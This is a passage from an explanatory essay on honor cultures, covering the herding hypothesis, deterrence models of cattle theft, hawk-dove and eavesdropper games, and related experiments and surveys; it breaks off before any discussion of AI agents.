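# Honor cultures where law enforcement is weak: game-theoretic models, evidence and the case of AI agents

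## What an honor culture is and what problem it answers

In the Scottish Highlands before the Industrial Revolution, much of the ground was too steep and rocky to farm, and families lived off cattle, sheep and pigs. Thieves could drive them away overnight. Word of the theft might take a day or more to reach the nearest law officer, and by then the thieves could have rebranded the animals, butchered them or hidden them somewhere remote. *The Pursuit of Honor* (Cross and Üskül, 2022) uses this case to explain why a herder would build a reputation for striking back hard at any threat to his property. Thieves who had heard of him would leave his herd alone.

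An honor culture is a society in which people lose standing if they leave a wrong unanswered and regain it by retaliating against the offender, even when they suffer greatly for it. Anthropologists first described such societies in Greece and Spain in the 1960s. Researchers have since applied the label to much of the Mediterranean and the Middle East, Latin America, parts of South Asia, and the southern and mountain states of the United States. An insult or a shove can call for retaliation, just as a theft can, and the quarrels that end in a killing often look trivial to outsiders.

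The word "honor" also covers things that have little to do with payback, such as honesty, sexual propriety and a family's good name. People in honor cultures feel bound to return hospitality as well as injuries. A narrower definition is more useful for explaining why retaliation spreads. Moritz (2008), in *A Critical Examination of Honor Cultures and Herding Societies in Africa*, uses the scholar Frank Stewart's definition that a man must counterattack when someone impugns his honor, or he loses it.

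### Honor, dignity and face

Psychologists usually define honor cultures by contrast with two other types of culture. *Within- and between-culture variation* (Leung and Cohen, 2011) introduced this scheme, which distinguishes the three by where a person's worth comes from.

In a dignity culture, the type associated with societies of western European heritage, everyone is born with equal worth that nobody else can take away. An insult may hurt, but it does not lower the victim's worth. He can ignore it or, if the offence is serious, go to the law, because punishment is the state's job. In a face culture, the type associated with East Asia, worth depends on other people, as it does in an honor culture, but people keep it by filling their proper place in a hierarchy, staying modest and preserving harmony in the group. The victim of an insult has no duty to retaliate. Other members of the group,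 or someone of higher rank, will deal with the offender.

On this view, people in dignity and face cultures can rely on third-party enforcement, in which someone outside the dispute punishes the offender or provides redress, while victims in an honor culture have to punish the offender or obtain redress themselves.

These are ideal types, and real individuals and countries fit them loosely. Individuals differ in how far they accept the ideals around them, and in two experiments Leung and Cohen found that the type of person who behaved most honestly and helpfully in one culture was the type least likely to do so in another. *Are Mediterranean Societies “Cultures of Honor?”* (Vignoles, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,942 students in 11 societies and 5,471 adults in 14 about which values they held and which they thought their society prized. Respondents in the Middle East and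 North Africa saw honor values as most normal where they lived, followed by those in southeastern Europe. Spaniards and Italians gave answers comparable to those of the British, Americans, Japanese and Koreans. Some of the founding fieldwork took place in Spain, so either the label was always too broad or the country has changed since. A survey at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

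In the same surveys, Mediterranean respondents differed from the rest on several measures of how people think about themselves and others. People's beliefs about what their society valued, rather than their own values, accounted for a number of these differences. For example, someone can think a feud is stupid and still expect his neighbors to despise him for staying out of it.

### The herding hypothesis

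In *Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen (1996) asked why the American South had long been more violent than the North. They drew on historical and ethnographic accounts of herding peoples around the world and argued that the South had inherited the same habits. Their explanation consists of several linked claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

A herder's wealth is portable, so he can lose his whole livelihood in one raid, while a farmer's land can't be carried off. If this difference matters as much as the hypothesis requires, herding peoples should be more prone to revenge than comparable farmers, which researchers can test.

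The herder must also have nobody to turn to. *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, by Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, describes law enforcement in the frontier South as inadequate, corrupt or too far away, and cites a North Carolina proverb that every man should be "sheriff on his own hearth". But even where the state is weak, people sometimes have other protection. Moritz points out that among the Turkana, a herding people of Kenya, a council of elders banishes members who steal livestock from their own people. A proper test therefore has to measure whether anyone, police or not, enforces the rules, which is harder than measuring the distance to a police station.

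Given both conditions, a man is supposed to gain from a reputation for retaliation, meaning what others believe about how likely he is to strike back, because a thief who expects to lose more than he gains will not attempt the theft. This deterrence works only if the thief knows whose herd he is looking at. Moritz accepts that this condition holds for the Sarakatsani, shepherds in Greece, each of whom had to advertise that he was ready to defend his animals. He doubts it for most of Africa, where the main threat comes from raiders of other ethnic groups who have never heard of the individual owner. There the group's reputation matters more. The FulBe herders he studied in northern Cameroon also did not answer every theft with violence. They fought off raiding fishermen, fled from heavily armed robbers when they could, took former employees who stole from them to the police, and used social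 pressure against thieves of their own people.

On Cohen and colleagues' account, retaliation grew from a useful habit into an obligation because a Southerner who let an affront pass was admitting that he was an easy mark. He had to retaliate even over small things, as a warning to the community. They add that these norms survived after the frontier had closed and the herds had lost their importance. Some of their evidence fits this account well. The homicide rate among white men is higher in the South than in the North, but only for killings that grow out of arguments, not for those committed during a robbery or burglary. In surveys, southern white men were no more likely than others to approve of violence in general, but they approved of it more often when a man used it to protect himself or to answer an insult.

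The older explanations for Southern violence are chiefly heat, poverty and the legacy of slavery. Nisbett dismissed all three as insignificant in an interview that Gilbert reported in *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence*. In the journal article, he and his co-authors concede that each has some evidence behind it and call honor the best single explanation, which is easier to defend. Nisbett's account in the interview also implies that herding is only one way an honor culture can begin. He traced the first wave of Southern touchiness to 17th-century English cavaliers, who had learned from medieval ideals of knighthood that a man must answer every insult with force. Settlers from the Irish and Scottish borderlands, where people did live by herding, arrived about a hundred years later and reinforced it.

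### Why anyone would believe the threat

The hypothesis assumes without explanation that thieves believe the herder will strike back, though on the face of it they should not.

A rough example, measured in cows, shows the difficulty. A thief takes four cows from a herder. If the herder retaliates, he loses the equivalent of three more cows in danger and lost days, gets one cow back, and does the thief another six cows' worth of harm. The herder is therefore down 4 if he lets the matter drop and 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 if he retaliates. The thief gains 4 if the herder does nothing and ends at 4 − 1 − 6 = −3 if the herder retaliates. With no theft, both stay at 0.

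Game theorists call such numbers payoffs. A payoff sums up everything a person cares about in an outcome, so it can include fear or shame as well as cattle. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each person, such that nobody could do better by changing his own choice alone. This game has two equilibria. In one, the thief steals and the herder does not retaliate. In the other, the thief does not steal because he knows the herder would retaliate. The herder much prefers the second, and he loses nothing by being ready to retaliate, because he never has to carry out the threat.

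The second equilibrium holds only as long as nobody tests the herder's threat. Once the cows are gone, the herder gets −4 if he stays at home and −6 if he carries out the threat, so he stays at home. A thief who thinks one step ahead knows this beforehand. Game theorists therefore usually discard equilibria that rest on threats a person would not want to carry out, which here leaves only the equilibrium with the theft.

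The herder's threat to retaliate can become believable in several ways, all of which change his payoffs at the moment of decision. Suppose that neighbors who see him do nothing conclude that he is a poor ally and a careless guardian of property, and stop doing business with him. If that would leave him worse off than losing two cows, retaliating becomes the better choice and the threat is believable. The neighbors don't have to sacrifice anything for this to work. Retaliating may also deter other thieves. If word gets around that he did nothing, he may lose more animals next month, so revenge that isn't worthwhile as a response to one theft may be worthwhile if it prevents several. Game-theoretic models can be used to work out how large that benefit must be.

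A third way out is to have a temper. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a person can gain in a conflict by giving up the freedom to back down. Robert Frank, also an economist, applied the idea to emotions in 1988. A man who flies into a rage when robbed does not stop to compare −4 with −6, and people who know this about him leave his cows alone. He ends up worse off whenever someone provokes him, but few people will provoke him if his temper is well known.

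The insult experiments of Cohen and colleagues suggest that such a disposition exists and that upbringing affects it. The participants were white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in either the North or the South, 83 of them in the first experiment. The men walked down a narrow hallway, where an accomplice of the experimenters bumped some of them with his shoulder and swore at them. A control group made the same walk undisturbed. The insult had relatively little effect on the Northerners. The insulted Southerners were more likely to think that the incident had damaged their reputation as men. Their levels of testosterone and the stress hormone cortisol also rose more, and they behaved more aggressively afterwards.

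These students were well off and had chosen to leave the South, and the experimenters reasonably suspect that a representative sample would have shown a wider gap. Moritz cites critics who doubt that a code of honor, rather than some other regional difference, caused the reactions. Either way, the experiments address only half of Frank's argument. They show men getting angry and losing their composure, but they did not test whether such anger deters anyone.

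### Hawks and doves

Unlike a theft, where one party owns the cows and the other takes them, many disputes are ones that either party could press, as when two herders reach the same waterhole or two men want the same seat. The standard model of such disputes is the hawk-dove game, which grew out of work by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price in the early 1970s on why animals of one species rarely fight to the death.

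Two individuals contest a resource worth V. Each can play hawk, fighting until he wins or gets hurt, or dove, putting on a threatening display but giving way if the other attacks. If two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win V or to be injured and lose C. A hawk who meets a dove takes the whole resource. Two doves share it or settle the contest by chance, so each gets half on average. The table shows the payoff to the player on the left, first in general and then for V = 4 and C = 10.

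| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| **Plays dove** | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

If V is larger than C, playing hawk is better whatever the other player does, so everyone fights. In the table, an injury does more harm than the prize is worth, so the best choice depends on the opponent. A player does better as a hawk against a dove (4 rather than 2) and as a dove against a hawk (0 rather than −3). A man whom everyone expects to fight therefore gets the whole prize without fighting, and members of an honor culture compete for this advantage. The table does not show how he gets people to expect him to fight.

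Unlike the players so far, those in an evolutionary model need not calculate. Each individual has a fixed strategy and is paired with others at random. Strategies that earn more spread, either because others copy them or because the individuals using them leave more offspring. If 10 percent of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 4 = 3.3 on average and a dove earns 1.8, so hawks increase. At 70 percent hawks, a hawk averages −0.9 and a dove 0.6, so hawks decline. The two strategies earn the same when the share of hawks is V/C, here 40 percent, and the population settles there without anyone choosing that outcome. Everyone then averages 1.2 per contest, and no individual can earn more by switching, though a population made up only of doves would average 2.

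Unlike a man of honor, a hawk attacks people who have done nothing to him. Maynard Smith and Price also tested a strategy called Retaliator, which behaves like a dove until attacked and then fights back. In a simple version with the numbers above, retaliators live in peace and earn 2 each, while a lone hawk among them earns −3 and disappears. But doves do just as well as retaliators when there are no hawks, so their numbers can drift upward. Once doves make up more than five sevenths of the population, hawks can again do better than the others. When hawks return, a dove who meets one loses nothing, while a retaliator loses 3. This is the same problem the herder faced, although here it arises without anyone reasoning about it. Retaliators keep hawks away from everybody, but doves share that protection without bearing the losses from fighting. The result depends on hawks being unable to tell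 a retaliator from a dove before they attack.

Once a model gives individuals memories, neighbors and gossip, the algebra soon becomes unmanageable. Researchers then often use an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many individuals follow simple rules and the researcher observes the overall pattern that results. The individuals can differ in strength, move about, remember who fought back last time, or call the police and get no response. But a result may depend on a rule or number that the programmer chose arbitrarily, so it deserves trust only if it still holds when someone changes that choice.

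## When a reputation for retaliation is worth its cost

The cattle example ended after a single theft, but most owners expect thieves to come again. A small model can illustrate how much retaliating today is worth to an owner who wants to deter them. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

In each period, say a grazing season, an owner meets a different potential thief. If the thief steals, the owner can retaliate or do nothing. Either way, a court may fine the thief, but the owner gets none of the money. Some potential thieves know how the owner has responded to earlier thefts, and the rest know nothing about him.

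| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g | What the thief gains from a theft | 10 |
| L | What the owner loses | 10 |
| h | Harm that retaliation does to the thief | 15 |
| k | Cost of retaliating to the owner | 30 |
| F | The fine | 40 |
| q | Probability that the court imposes it | varies |
| s | Share of thieves who know the owner's record | varies |
| δ | Weight the owner puts today on a loss one period ahead | 0.9 |

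### The thief's choice

A thief who expects no retaliation steals if his gain g is larger than the average fine qF. One who expects retaliation steals only if g is larger than qF + h. A reputation for retaliation therefore changes what thieves do only if qF is at least g − h but less than g. If qF is higher, the court deters thieves by itself, and if it is lower, they steal even from someone they know will retaliate.

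With the numbers in the table, g − h is −5, so the lower limit has no effect. Reputation can matter from no court up to q = 0.25, where the average fine reaches 10 and nobody steals from anyone.

The lower limit on q matters when the prize is large. If the thief would gain 20, the threat of 15 in harm no longer deters him. The owner's reputation then protects him only if q is at least 0.125, which makes the average fine large enough to add the missing 5. A herder with very valuable animals and no court to help him may need brothers and cousins who will help him retaliate, since they increase the harm he can do.

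### The owner's choice

Suppose q is below 0.25 and a thief has just taken the owner's animals. That loss is past, so the owner compares only what follows from always yielding and from always retaliating.

If he always yields, he loses nothing now and L in every later period. The present value of these losses is δL + δ²L + δ³L + … = δL/(1 − δ).

If he always retaliates, he pays k now. From the next period on, thieves who know his record leave him alone. The others take him for an ordinary owner who will do nothing, so they steal, and he loses L and spends k again. His average loss per period is (1 − s)(L + k). Retaliating is at least as good as yielding when

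k + δ(1 − s)(L + k)/(1 − δ) ≤ δL/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

k(1 − δ) + δ(1 − s)(L + k) ≤ δL.

After multiplying out the brackets, the terms δL and δk cancel, which leaves k(1 − δs) ≤ δsL, or

k ≤ δsL/(1 − δs).

The right side is the value of the thefts that one act of retaliation prevents. It equals L × (δs + (δs)² + (δs)³ + …), the losses the owner avoids for as long as every thief who comes along has heard of him. When a thief who hasn't heard of him steals, that run of prevented thefts ends, and the owner has to decide whether to retaliate and lose k again.

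He gains nothing by delaying retaliation. If thieves judged him only by his latest response, he could yield today and restore his reputation by retaliating after the next theft. But he would lose another L by waiting and face the same choice one period later, so the condition for retaliating now is unchanged.

If every thief knows the owner's record, the right side is 90. Retaliation costs 30, so it is well worth it, even though the owner spends three times what the thief took. The right side shrinks quickly as more of the thieves are strangers who don't know his record.

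| Share of thieves who know the record (s) | Value of one act of retaliation | Worth a cost of 30? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | Yes |
| 0.9 | about 43 | Yes |
| 5/6 | 30 | Just |
| 0.75 | about 21 | No |
| 0.5 | about 8 | No |

In these examples the owner loses twice as much from the retaliation as the thief does. The threat can still work. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that a threat to smash an old car with a new one can succeed if the other driver believes it. Slantchev (2014), in the deterrence lecture notes for *National Security Strategy*, likewise rejects the common view that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the person who carries it out. The thief cares whether h exceeds his own gain, and the owner cares whether k is smaller than his future losses.

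### What the quantities mean in life

The condition can also be written as δs ≥ k/(k + L), so it depends on the product of patience (δ) and gossip (s). With the numbers above, that product must be at least 0.75. An owner with δ = 0.9 therefore needs five sixths of thieves to know about him, and an owner with δ below 0.75 should yield even if all of them do.

The herding hypothesis enters the model through L, because portable wealth raises it. If a thief can carry off only a few sheaves from a farmer, so that L is 3, one act of retaliation is worth at most 27 and the farmer does better to let the theft go. L stands for future losses, and the formula does not include the size of the loss that provoked the retaliation. If potential thieves treat a man's response to an insult as a sign of what he would do about a theft, he can gain by spending 30 to answer an insult that caused him no loss. Schelling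 likewise argued that threats in general are credible because of the long-run value of having carried one out, whatever the person gains in the particular case. This would explain why quarrels in honor cultures look trivial to outsiders, who see only the incident.

The share of informed thieves, s, depends on how much people gossip, how often they move and how many of them there are. In Schelling's terms, someone who stakes his reputation on a threat needs publicity, because other people must know both what he said he would do and what he did. A herder whose neighbors constantly talk about such things has a high s. An individual's s is close to zero against the raiders from other ethnic groups whom Moritz described in Africa, and in the model courage cannot make up for that. The thief also has a reason to ask around, since robbing a retaliator by mistake leaves him with 10 − 15 = −5 even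 without a court. Where people can find out easily, both sides therefore help to spread the owner's record.

Besides patience, δ reflects how soon the next thief is likely to come and whether the owner will still be there. Schelling noted that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist, because everyone can see that it has to protect its reputation for the next accident. Similarly, a union that deals with many firms can stake its reputation on a wage demand in a way that a firm dealing only with that union cannot.

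Retaliating to build a reputation makes sense only if nobody knows for certain which period will be the last. If everyone knew, the owner would have no reason to retaliate in the final period, so informed thieves would rob him then whatever he had done before. Retaliating in the period before that would therefore gain him nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The economist Reinhard Selten described this problem in 1978 using the example of a chain store that faces a new competitor in one town after another.

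With no future (δ = 0) or no informed thieves (s = 0), the right side of the condition is zero and no costly threat is worth carrying out. This agrees with *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002), which found that if a threat can be carried out only once and doing so would cost the threatener anything, he cannot use it to extract money unless he can bind himself in advance.

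### Two ways in which courts remove the incentive

A court can make the reputation unnecessary by deterring thieves. At q = 0.25, an owner who yields is as safe as one who retaliates, so an owner who still pays 30 to retaliate gets no extra protection for his money. In the model, the reputation loses its value all at once because every thief has the same gain. If gains ranged from 6 to 14, the court would deter thieves with the smallest gain at q = 0.15 and those with the largest at q = 0.35, and the reputation's value would shrink gradually in between.

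Courts can also punish the man who retaliates, which adds an expected penalty to k. The penalty needed to make him yield depends on how widely gossip spreads his record. It must exceed 60 if every thief knows the record, but about 13 is enough if nine in ten do. The penalty may also reduce s, because an owner who takes revenge at night and denies it to the judge gains little reputation unless the neighbors know what he did and won't testify.

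Punishing revenge and fining more thieves both end retaliation, but only the second protects the owner from theft. Suppose all thieves know his record and the court fines only one thief in ten. Once he has a reputation for retaliation, nobody robs him. If the state then punishes revenge severely but does no more about theft, he stops retaliating, and thieves who gain 10 and pay an average fine of 4 rob him in every period. He has good reason to resent this state and to hide his feuds from it. If the state had instead raised q, the share of thieves fined, to 0.25, he would have given up retaliation and been no worse off. A fall in revenge killings therefore does not by itself show that people have come to trust the courts.

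### Where a temper helps

So far the owner has chosen whichever response loses him less after a theft, but this can leave him worse off overall. When s = 0.8, a man who always retaliates, and whom informed thieves know to be a retaliator from the beginning, loses an average of 0.2 × 40 = 8 per period, while a man who always yields loses 10. But just after a theft, a man who retaliates loses 30 now and 72 later, a total of 102, while one who yields loses 90. A calculating owner therefore yields. Informed thieves can foresee this, so he never gets the benefit of being a retaliator.

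A temper of the kind Frank described can close the gap. If revenge gives the owner satisfaction worth 5 each time, its net cost to him is 25, and at s = 0.8 he prefers to retaliate. Counting only cattle and injuries, he still loses 8 per period, while a calm man who yields loses 10. A calm man could pretend to want revenge whatever the harm to himself, but Schelling thought that giving this impression probably came most easily to "the truly revengeful".

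Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, distinguishes affections, which are lasting goodwill or ill will toward particular people, from passions, which are responses to what someone has just done. Either can induce a selfish person to cooperate, but he argues that emotional people can survive competition with calculating ones only if they gain materially, not just emotionally. In the model, avenging every theft leaves a man materially better off only when s is above 0.75. At s = 0.7, a man with a strong enough temper would still avenge every theft, and might enjoy it, but he would lose 12 per period while his calm neighbor lost 10. If material success decides which dispositions people pass on, tempers like his should become rarer.

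Philosophers have asked whether a calm person could decide to retaliate by reasoning that his life will go better under a plan that includes revenge. David Gauthier's 1984 theory allowed this. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) kept the argument for assurances but abandoned it for threats. The two differ in that someone who keeps an assurance has usually already benefited from giving it, while someone whose threat has failed has gained nothing from making it.

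*Credible Threats*, a draft paper by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), reports an experiment with numbers close to the model's. In each round, one player could split $20 in the other player's favor or grab $10 of the other's portion. The victim could accept the grab or punish it, which left both players with nothing. Punishing cost the victim $1 to $5, depending on the version, and the grabber the rest of the $20. In the version where it cost the victim $5 and the grabber $15, g, L and h are the same as in the model, and only k is lower, at 5 instead of 30. The 294 participants played 20 rounds with changing partners, so they had little chance to build a personal reputation.

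In the simplest version, without messages, 65 percent of victims punished anyway when it cost $1, but only 8 percent did when it cost $5. The first players behaved as if they expected this, and 68 percent shared when punishment was cheap, compared with 8 percent when it was expensive. Anger alone was therefore often enough to motivate cheap revenge, but rarely expensive revenge. Revenge costs the owner in the model six times as much as the most expensive punishment in the laboratory, although real herders may be angrier than people who have lost $10 in an experiment.

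The draft's theory attributes the anger to disappointed expectations. A victim who expected the other player to share is frustrated by losing $10, and a sensitivity, θ, measures how much this frustration makes him want to hurt the grabber. He punishes if θ × 10 × (the grabber's money) is larger than the money he gives up, which requires a θ above 1/190 when punishment costs $1 and above 1/30 when it costs $5. A victim who expected the grab isn't frustrated and accepts it, however high his θ. A victim who makes a threat that he expects the other player to believe raises his own expectations, so if the other player grabs anyway, he is angrier than he would have been without the threat.

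When the second players could send a message first, more than half of the messages contained a threat, and the overall share of first players who shared rose from 41 to 58 percent. In the simplest version, victims who had made a threat punished 43 percent of the time, against 18 percent of those who had sent some other message. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of making a threat, because the senders chose their own messages and those who meant to punish had more reason to threaten. Overall, victims punished about 30 percent of the time with and without messages, but this figure covers only second players whose partners had grabbed despite any message. Dufwenberg and colleagues also asked all second players, before the first player moved, how likely they were to punish. The average answer in the simplest version was 45 percent with messages and 38 percent without. So making a threat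 probably makes people somewhat more willing to carry it out, but the evidence that threats deter grabbing is clearer.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that thieves calculate, which broadly fits the players who shared less as punishment became more expensive. But some thieves are drunk or desperate. Schelling observed that a threat cannot deter an adversary who is too dull to understand it or too weak to control the people he represents, such as a chief whose young men go raiding without his permission. Thieves who cannot be deterred have the same effect on the owner as strangers, so s should count only those who know his record and act on it.

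The assumption about strangers matters more. They steal because they expect an ordinary owner to do nothing, which is reasonable only where few owners retaliate. Without a court, a stranger who expects at least two thirds of owners to retaliate stays away from all of them, since two thirds of 15 is 10. In such a place a retaliator is safe from everyone, while a man who has let a theft pass becomes the target of every thief who hears about it. He then loses δsL/(1 − δ), or 90s, by yielding, and retaliating is the better choice once a third of thieves are informed. If half of them are, a man should do what the owners around him do, whether that is yielding or retaliating. Two valleys with the same herds, gossip and lack of police could therefore have opposite customs, and either custom could last. An honor culture can also survive with less gossip than it needed to start.

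In the model, a dispute ends after one act of retaliation, and the victim never retaliates against the wrong person. In reality, the thief's relatives may strike back, which raises k, perhaps with no clear upper limit, and a mistaken attack can start a new dispute.

The owner also recovers nothing. In the original cattle example, the herder lost four cows to the thief, and his net loss from revenge was only two because he got one back. With δ = 0.9, he should retaliate if at least 37 percent of thieves would hear of it. Without the recovered cow, the figure would be 48 percent. Compensation from a court, by contrast, raises the share of thieves who must hear of it. If the court fines one thief in ten and also makes him return what he took, the owner's average loss drops from 10 to 9, and the required share rises from 83 to 85 percent. Such a court deters nobody, since a thief who gains 10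 loses only 5 on average in fines and returned goods. But it makes retaliation slightly less worthwhile because the owner loses less to theft.

Finally, real owners can choose how much harm to do. An owner who meets strangers sometimes has to carry out his threat, so he should do no more harm than it takes to deter thieves. Schelling argued that a deterrent threat cannot be too large as long as it is believable, but his reason was that nobody has to carry out a threat that works. Suppose the owner loses two for each unit of harm he does. Without a court, he needs to do the thief 10 in harm, so he loses 20, and retaliating is worthwhile if at least 74 percent of thieves know his record. If the court fines one thief in eight, 5 in harm is enough, so he loses only 10, and retaliating is worthwhile if at least 56 percent know his record. A better court can thus make a reputation for retaliation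 easier to keep, up to the point where the court deters thieves by itself. More men may then find such a reputation worth having, even as their revenge becomes milder.

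## How retaliation spreads when bystanders learn who fights back

Revenge benefits an owner only if enough thieves hear of it, and the calculation so far used a fixed number of thieves who do. But bystanders choose whether to learn who fights back, and how they use that knowledge affects whether fighting back is worthwhile. Evolutionary models can track how the behavior of owners and bystanders changes together.

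### Eavesdroppers in the hawk-dove game

Many animals watch others fight. Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* mentions Siamese fighting fish and nightingales, and describes a 2001 model in which the Cambridge researcher Rufus Johnstone added such onlookers to the hawk-dove game. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) restates his model and extends it to contests between relatives.

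Besides hawks and doves, Johnstone's population contains eavesdroppers. An eavesdropper plays dove against an opponent who won his last contest and hawk against one who lost it. He has never met the opponent before and knows nothing else about him.

The last result is a useful clue because hawks win more often than doves. Let H, D and E be the shares of hawks, doves and eavesdroppers. A hawk beats half of the hawks he meets and all of the doves. An eavesdropper gives way to him if he won his last contest and otherwise fights him on even terms. If w is the probability that a hawk won his last contest, then

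w = H/2 + D + E(1 + w)/2,

which gives w = (1 + D)/(2 − E). A dove wins only when the opponent also holds back and chance favors the dove. The same reasoning gives a dove a probability of D/(2 − E).

All three strategies earn the same when their shares are as follows, where V is the value of the prize and C is the loss from an injury, as before.

| Strategy | Share at equilibrium | With V = 4 and C = 10 |
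|---|---|---|
| Hawk | V/C | 40% |
| Eavesdropper | 8V(C − V)/(C(C + 8V)) | 46% |
| Dove | (C − V)/(C + 8V) | 14% |

Some eavesdroppers survive whenever the harm from an injury (C) exceeds the value of the prize (V). Their share of the population peaks at one half, when C is four times V.

The share of hawks is the same as it was without eavesdroppers, but there is much more fighting. Both sides fought in 16 percent of contests when the population was 40 percent hawks and 60 percent doves, and they fight in 33 percent when there are eavesdroppers. Two hawks still meet in 16 percent of contests. The other 17 percent involve at least one eavesdropper, who attacks an opponent because it lost its last contest, but the opponent is a hawk or another eavesdropper attacking for the same reason. The average payoff per contest falls from 1.2 to 0.37, so everyone is worse off than when nobody had information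 about their opponents, even though that information is useful to each eavesdropper.

Winning now also brings more than the prize, because the next eavesdropper will give way to a winner. So hawks can keep their share even though they meet far fewer doves. *Better feared than loved* (Long, 2015) includes the same kind of motive in a model without evolution, where people fight partly because of what observers will believe about them.

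Everyone in Johnstone's model fights equally well, so bystanders learn from a win only that the winner is likely to fight. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt let fighting ability vary, so bystanders also learn from a fight's result about strength they can't observe directly.

In Johnstone's model, the contestants are unrelated. Baker and colleagues add relatedness, which makes an individual more likely than chance to meet someone with the same strategy. Eavesdropping is most common at intermediate relatedness, at least when the prize is large compared with the harm from injury. At high relatedness, doves take over and fighting stops. The doubling of fights in the example therefore applies to people who quarrel mostly with non-relatives.

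### Three generations by hand

An example population of 100 shows how the change happens. To keep the arithmetic simple, it starts with 20 hawks, 40 doves and 40 eavesdroppers. V is again 4 and C is again 10.

A hawk won his last contest with probability 1.4/1.6 = 0.875, and a dove with probability 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. Every contest has one winner and one loser, so the average probability of winning across the population must be 0.5. Eavesdroppers must therefore have won their last contest with probability 0.5625.

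A hawk's average payoff is the sum of 0.2 × (−3) from other hawks, 0.4 × 4 from doves, and 0.4 × (0.875 × 4 + 0.125 × (−3)) from eavesdroppers. That is −0.6 + 1.6 + 1.25 = 2.25.

A dove gets nothing from hawks and 0.4 × 2 from other doves. An eavesdropper shares with a dove only if the dove won its last contest, which adds 0.4 × 0.25 × 2 and brings the dove's total to 1.

An eavesdropper fights only those hawks who lost last time, so meetings with hawks lower his average payoff by 0.2 × 0.125 × 3 = 0.075. Meetings with doves raise it by 0.4 × (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 4) = 1.4. When two eavesdroppers meet, both fight if both lost last time, both hold back if both won, and otherwise the recent winner takes the prize. Each gets 1.04 on average, which adds 0.42 after multiplying by the eavesdroppers' share of 0.4. His total average payoff is about 1.74.

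Hawks therefore do best and doves worst. Suppose the number of people who copy a strategy is proportional to its average payoff plus 1, where the 1 stands for what people earn outside these contests. Hawks then have a weight of 3.25, eavesdroppers 2.74 and doves 2. Multiplying each weight by the strategy's current share and dividing by the sum of these products gives its share in the next generation. Repeating the calculation gives the generation after that.

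| Population | Hawks | Doves | Eavesdroppers | Choices to fight | Contests where both fight | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium without eavesdroppers | 40% | 60% | 0 | 40% | 16% | 1.20 |
| Generation 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 9% | 1.55 |
| Generation 2 | 26% | 31% | 43% | 47% | 14% | 1.28 |
| Generation 3 | 30% | 25% | 45% | 53% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Equilibrium with eavesdroppers | 40% | 14% | 46% | 63% | 33% | 0.37 |

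The column of choices to fight includes all hawks and half of the eavesdroppers, because half of the opponents an eavesdropper meets lost their last contest. Eavesdroppers attack these recent losers, who at first are mostly doves and give way. But eavesdroppers are also cautious toward recent winners, which helps hawks succeed and multiply. As doves become scarce, recent losers are more and more likely to fight back when attacked.

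### More willing to fight, but fewer fights

People in generation 2 choose to fight more often than people in the population without eavesdroppers (47 percent of the time instead of 40), but fewer of their contests become fights (14 percent instead of 16). A fight requires both sides to choose it, so if people chose without regard to the opponent, 22 percent of contests would be fights (0.47 × 0.47). The actual share is lower because people who know whom they are facing back down from those most likely to fight.

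Reputations can thus move people's readiness to fight and how often they fight in opposite directions. In Johnstone's model this happens only before the population reaches an equilibrium at which both are higher. McElreath (2003), in *Reputation and the evolution of conflict*, argued that it can also last. To explain honor specifically, he added to the hawk-dove game a strategy that takes the opponent's reputation into account.

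Retaliation does well when the prize is large compared with the harm from losing a fight, the community is stable, and people know one another's reputations well, though with some error. Under these conditions, people can become more willing to fight but fight less often.

The first condition makes sense because hawks are common when the prize is valuable. At V/C = 0.9, both sides would fight in 81 percent of contests if nobody knew anything about anyone, so knowing who fights back could prevent many harmful fights. A stable community gives a man time to use the reputation he has fought for, and δ played the same role for the owner of the cattle. A herding district where the same families stay for generations fits this better than a gold-rush town, even if neither has a sheriff.

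A society's reputation for violence is therefore poor evidence of how much violence it has. Where every man promises to avenge an insult, fights may be rare because few people dare to insult anyone, or people may actually fight, as they do in Johnstone's equilibrium.

In *Honor in the Wild*, Windzio and Baier (2023) studied more than 25,000 15-year-olds in over 1,300 school classes. They measured how strongly each pupil felt committed to answering an attack with violence, and how common this attitude was in the class. They drew on Maynard Smith and Price's Prober-Retaliator strategy. A Prober-Retaliator occasionally attacks without provocation, stops if the opponent fights back, and continues if not. Probing succeeds only against people who give way, so a class full of committed retaliators should discourage it.

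The results partly supported this. A pupil's own commitment to retaliation had less effect on his violence in classes where many others shared it, but the deterrent effect would have had to be unrealistically strong to bring violence in those classes down to the average. Windzio and Baier had also expected more violence where pupils' attitudes differed widely, because pupils who tested others would find easy victims there, but the data did not show this. Schools have teachers who can enforce rules, so they differ from places with weak law enforcement, and a survey cannot show that the attitudes came before the violence. Still, deterrence seems to have only partly limited violence among these pupils, even where many were willing to fight.

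### Paying to learn who fights back

In the models above, people can learn reputations without lowering their own payoff. In *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (2021), Berger and De Silva assume that people must give up some payoff to learn them, and let people decide whether to do so. This creates a problem for deterrence, because if all owners fight back, nobody needs to ask which ones do, and once nobody asks, an owner gains nothing by being known as a fighter.

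Their game is closer to cattle theft than the hawk-dove game is. A passerby can take an owner's property, worth *v*, or respect it. An owner who loses property can yield or fight, and a fight leaves both worse off by *c* on average. People switch between the two roles. Before deciding, the passerby can check the owner's reputation, which reduces the passerby's payoff by *a*. The passerby therefore has three sensible strategies: always take, always respect, or check and take only from owners with a reputation for yielding.

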